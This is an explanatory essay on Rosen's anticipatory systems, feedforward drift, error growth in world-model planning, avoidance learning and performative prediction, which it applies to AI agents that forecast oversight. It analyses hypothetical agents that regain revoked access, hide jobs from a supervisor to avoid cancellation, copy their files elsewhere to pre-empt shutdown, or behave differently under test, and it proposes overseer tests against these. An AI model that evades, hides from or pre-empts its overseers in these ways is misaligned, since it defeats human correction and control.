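In forward activation, this can harm a cell even when nothing in it has broken. In the earlier example, substance A speeds up the enzyme that removes B, and B settles at k₁/c = 1/0.2 = 5 units. Suppose a slow change in the cell's acidity raises the first enzyme's rate, k₁, from 1 to 1.5. B now settles at 7.5. Both enzymes still work, and the second responds to A as before, but that response evolved to fit a relation between A and B that no longer holds. *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* makes the same point about feedforward loops in bacteria. The loops contain only an implicit model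 of the process, so their performance can drift as subsystems change.

Rosen described what he called global failure in his essay *Cells and Senescence* (1978), which *Vintage biological frameworks* (2024) quotes at length. He argued that a network can "fail in some global sense without any component subsystem failing".

"Temporal spanning" is Rosen's term for the limited life of a model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier describe it as the interval during which the model still preserves the property the system depends on. In *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory*, Rosen's daughter, Judith Rosen (2022), uses it for the process by which a model goes out of date. In both accounts, the model eventually fails because its surroundings change in ways it doesn't represent.

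In another 1978 paper, *Feedforwards and Global System Failure*, Rosen proposed global failure as a general mechanism of ageing. A body contains many feedforward links, each tuned to conditions that slowly change. As the links go out of date, the body's responses suit its state less and less, even if tests of each cell would find nothing wrong. Replacing worn parts would then not cure ageing, because the fault lies in how the parts are matched. Rosen suggested studying simpler networks first, such as populations of coupled oscillators, to see how they lose their common rhythm.

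Few researchers on ageing seem to have adopted this explanation. Barth, Sieber and colleagues (2020) cite Rosen's paper in *Robustness during Aging*, but his mechanism is not among the nine theories they describe. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because they call their selection partly subjective and say that several hundred theories exist. Soto-Astorga and Letelier write that Rosen's ideas on anticipation have "mostly languished in obscurity", largely because of the dense mathematics.

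Biologists have found plenty of local damage in old animals, including broken DNA and misfolded proteins, so the global failure Rosen proposed may explain only part of ageing. Rosen complained that every observation about ageing could be made to fit every theory, but his own theory is open to the same complaint unless someone can measure the mismatch separately from the damage.

### Why feedforward can't notice its own drift

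A pure feedforward controller has access only to the disturbance signal and its own output, and neither changes when its model becomes inaccurate. In the heated room, the controller adds 2.5 kilowatts when the window contact signals an open window, whether the radiator is new or half blocked. Judith Rosen gives the example of a satellite navigation map that still directs drivers along a mountain road after a rockslide has removed it. The directions look the same as before, so a driver can find the error only by comparing them with the road.

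A feedback path makes that comparison. With the aged radiator described earlier, integral action adds the 0.28 kilowatts that the feedforward setting of 2.5 leaves out. This corrects the temperature and measures the drift, so an engineer who sees feedback add 0.28 kilowatts every time the window opens can change the feedforward setting to 2.78.

Feedback can also hide drift from anyone who monitors only the temperature. Suppose the radiator has 4 kilowatts in reserve. Feedback can hold the room at 20 degrees until the radiator's effect falls to 1.25 degrees per kilowatt. Below that, the room gets cold whenever the window stays open. Anyone who also monitored the feedback correction would have seen it growing for years beforehand.

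Soto-Astorga and Letelier describe learning as a way for an organism to restore the match between its model and its surroundings. They think Robert Rosen's framework doesn't naturally provide this, although his chapter on anticipation includes sections on adaptation and learning. Some models can't change within one lifetime. Judith Rosen notes that a fish's gills are in effect a prediction that the fish will live in water, and only evolution can revise that prediction. She argues that rapid environmental change is dangerous because it happens faster than evolution can revise such models.

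Measuring the result helps only if the system can distinguish cases that call for different actions. Tanaka (1992), in *Anticipatory system and Systems failures*, studied controllers that observe only broad categories of states. Such a controller may choose an action that is right for the category it observes but wrong for the real state. Tanaka calls this a mis-chosen rule. For example, an agent that treats every loss of access alike may look for another way in after a supervisor has deliberately revoked its access.

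Tanaka adds that such a controller can't determine whether its categories are adequate, because that depends on states it doesn't observe. It can refine them only after a wrongly chosen rule has caused a failure. An agent that wrongly predicts interference may therefore have a model that was once correct. Suppose its former supervisor cancelled long jobs but the new one doesn't. If the agent still splits its work into short jobs, its records will contain nothing unusual.

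### Errors that build up in AI planning

An AI agent that plans with a learned world model predicts one step, feeds that prediction back into the model, and predicts the next. Each step adds a new error and passes on the old ones. If a single step adds an error of at most ε, and the system multiplies existing errors by L per step, the error after H steps is at most

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

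| Effect of one step on existing errors | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks them by 10 percent | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Enlarges them by 10 percent | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The same one-step accuracy can be ample in a room, which forgets its past, and useless in a system whose deviations grow.

A model's predictions can also lead it into situations that its training never covered. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to generate the video game Doom frame by frame from the player's actions. When the network worked from its own earlier frames, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 steps, even in a scene where the player stood still. Adding noise to the earlier frames during training largely fixed this, because the network learned to correct flawed input.

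Designers also limit how far ahead a model predicts before it starts again from real data. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft. It practises in imagined sequences of only about fifteen steps. Each sequence starts from a state based on real experience, and the agent uses a learned estimate of the reward that would follow the last step.

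Agents usually limit the accumulation of prediction errors by replanning after each observation. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, to control a robot arm this way. The system searched for a sequence of movements whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal, carried out the first movement, then made a new observation and replanned. They still list the accumulation of errors over long predictions as a limitation, and they supplied pictures of intermediate goals for tasks such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

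Replanning corrects the agent's estimate of where it is, but not the model that predicts what comes next. It also can't reverse a step that has already done harm. A planner also tends to select the plans whose value its model overestimates most. Suppose 100 plans are all worth zero, and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 2.5. Searching through more plans increases this overestimate.

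A forecast that someone will intervene often depends on a long chain of predicted events. An agent might predict that its test will fail, that the failure will trigger an alert, that a manager will read the alert, and so on until the manager cancels the project. If the chain has twelve steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the probability that all twelve happen is only 28 percent. If the first six happen as predicted, the probability rises to 53 percent. An agent that waits and replans will often find that one of the steps didn't happen, so early precautions against a distant intervention should take little effort and be easy to undo.

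### When prevention hides the evidence

Replanning relies on observations that could show the forecast was wrong, and preventing the predicted event removes those observations. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne demonstrated this in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953). They put dogs in a box divided by a barrier. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a severe shock until the dog jumped to the other side. After a few shocks, most dogs began to jump during the ten seconds and so avoided the shock.

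The experimenters then turned the shocks off. The dogs typically kept jumping at the signal for 200 trials, with no sign of stopping, and many jumped faster than before. Little had changed from a dog's perspective, because it jumped and felt no shock, just as it had when the shocks were on.

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) tried several ways to stop the jumping. In one, a glass barrier kept the dog in place after the signal so that it could experience that no shock came. In another, the dog received a shock on the side it jumped to. Neither method worked with most of the dogs, but combining them usually did. Later experiments with rats showed more clearly that blocking the response for a time speeds up its extinction. Therapists treat compulsions similarly, by exposing patients to what they fear while the patients refrain from the ritual.

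Seligman and Johnston (1973), in *A Cognitive Theory of Avoidance Learning*, explained persistent avoidance in terms of two expectations. The animal expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. Jumping confirms the first expectation but never tests the second. Avoidance learned with milder shocks often fades sooner, but any system that always takes its precaution has the same problem, because it never observes what would happen without it.

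Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that its supervisor will cancel its job every Friday unless it hides the job, and otherwise thinks the supervisor will never cancel it. If hiding always works, a quiet Friday is certain under both hypotheses:

0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

The agent should still be 90 percent sure of the threat after a hundred quiet Fridays if hiding the job always works. If hiding works only nine times in ten, each quiet Friday is slight evidence against the threat, and the agent's confidence falls below one half after 21 of them. A single quiet Friday on which the agent doesn't hide the job would disprove the threat as the agent has defined it.

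An agent may never test whether its precaution is needed if it regards the predicted event as a terminal disturbance. A dog that stays in place risks one shock, but an agent that stays in view estimates that it is risking everything it is trying to achieve. Overseers therefore have to provide the evidence. They can block the precaution in a copy of the agent's environment that they can restore, much as the glass barrier blocked the dog's escape, or show the agent a record of similar jobs that ran openly and were not cancelled.

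Overseers also struggle to check an agent's claim that it prevented disasters. Suppose it raises 200 alarms about server failures, takes a precaution each time, and no failure follows. The record is the same whether it prevented 200 failures or none. If the overseers choose 20 alarms at random, block the precautions and see one failure, they can estimate that about 5 percent of the alarms were justified. Even if they see no failures in the 20, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. They can run this test only where they can tolerate the failures, so they can't use it where failures would do the most harm.

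Overseers face the same difficulty when they intervene. Someone who stops an agent because it seems about to delete a database doesn't find out whether it would have done so. Overseers will overestimate the danger if they count every stop as a disaster averted, and underestimate it if they count only the disasters that occurred. Replaying the stopped run on a copy of the database can help, provided the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave differently.

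### Predictions that change what they predict

Blocking a precaution reveals what would have happened without it. Taking the precaution can hide this, and can even cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prediction leads people to make it false, as when a forecast of heavy traffic persuades so many drivers to stay at home that the roads are clear.

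When an agent acts on a prediction about people, it can cause the event it predicted. Suppose an agent expects a shutdown and copies its files to an unfamiliar server. An administrator notices the unexplained transfer and shuts the agent down. The agent's log now contains a correct prediction, although the administrator had no plan to intervene until the copying began. If the agent had asked whether a shutdown was planned, it would have learned the answer without giving anyone a reason to stop it.

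Soto-Astorga and Letelier add this kind of influence to Rosen's theory. Rosen's test of a model compares the predicted state with the actual one and assumes that the prediction doesn't affect how the world develops. They object that organisms partly create what they predict. Their example is the first bacteria to release oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. These bacteria changed the atmosphere so much that later organisms came to depend on oxygen.

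They replace Rosen's test with a loop:

s(t + h) = σ(μ(π(s(t)), m(t)))

Here s is the organism's internal signal, π selects an action, μ gives the action's effect on the surroundings m, and σ turns the result into a new signal. Their fixed-point condition requires that actions chosen using the model produce a world consistent with the model, while the organism keeps its organisation. They leave open when such fixed points exist and whether they are unique or stable, but regard living organisms as proof that some exist.

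A closely related theory in machine learning answers some of these questions. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), studies models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to. For instance, when a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that retraining it on that data would leave it unchanged.

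Suppose an agent forecasts that an intervention will happen with probability *p* and takes precautions in proportion to *p*. People notice, which changes the true probability to *q*(*p*). After each round, the agent uses the latest true probability as its new forecast.

| How people react to precautions | True probability q(p) | Successive forecasts | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild suspicion | 0.1 + 0.6p | 10, 16, 20, 22 percent … | 25 percent |
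| Strong suspicion | 0.1 + 1.2p, at most 1 | 10, 22, 36, 54 percent … | 100 percent |
| Mild reassurance | 0.9 − 0.6p | 90, 36, 68, 49 percent … | 56 percent |
| Strong reassurance | 0.9 − 1.2p, at least 0 | 90, 0, 90, 0 percent … | Never |

An agent that expects trouble might ask for approval as a precaution, so nobody needs to intervene. It then takes the lack of intervention as a sign that the danger has passed, stops asking, and provokes an intervention in the next round.

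Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the error measure. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, and a change in the forecast must cause a smaller change in the true probability. The two mild cases satisfy this condition, but strong suspicion doesn't, and it settles only because a probability can't exceed 1.

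The stable forecast need not be the one with the smallest error. The expected squared error of a forecast is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

Under mild suspicion, the stable forecast of 25 percent has an error of 0.19. A forecast of zero is wrong, since people still intervene 10 percent of the time. But its error is only 0.10, because people behave more predictably when they see no precautions. Under strong suspicion, the lowest error comes from forecasting an intervention with certainty, because that forecast causes people to intervene every time. Developers who reward an agent for accurate forecasts about people may therefore reward it for making those forecasts come true.

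The two theories overlap, but performative stability concerns a model and the data it produces, and doesn't require the system to maintain its own organisation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier claim that no reactive system can reach their kind of fixed point, and they classify present AI as reactive. However, a bank's model with fixed parameters can still change how borrowers behave, and retraining can bring it to a stable point. If their claim is right, it must be because their fixed point requires self-maintenance, since a machine's predictions can already change the data it is retrained on.

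An agent's record of accurate forecasts is therefore not enough to justify its precautions. Under mild suspicion, the agent forecasts a 25 percent chance of intervention and people intervene 25 percent of the time, but they would intervene only 10 percent of the time if it took no precautions. Its precautions cause three-fifths of the interventions. Overseers can test for this by having the agent record its forecasts and blocking it from acting on a random sample of them. If interventions are rarer when the agent is blocked, its precautions were provoking some of them.
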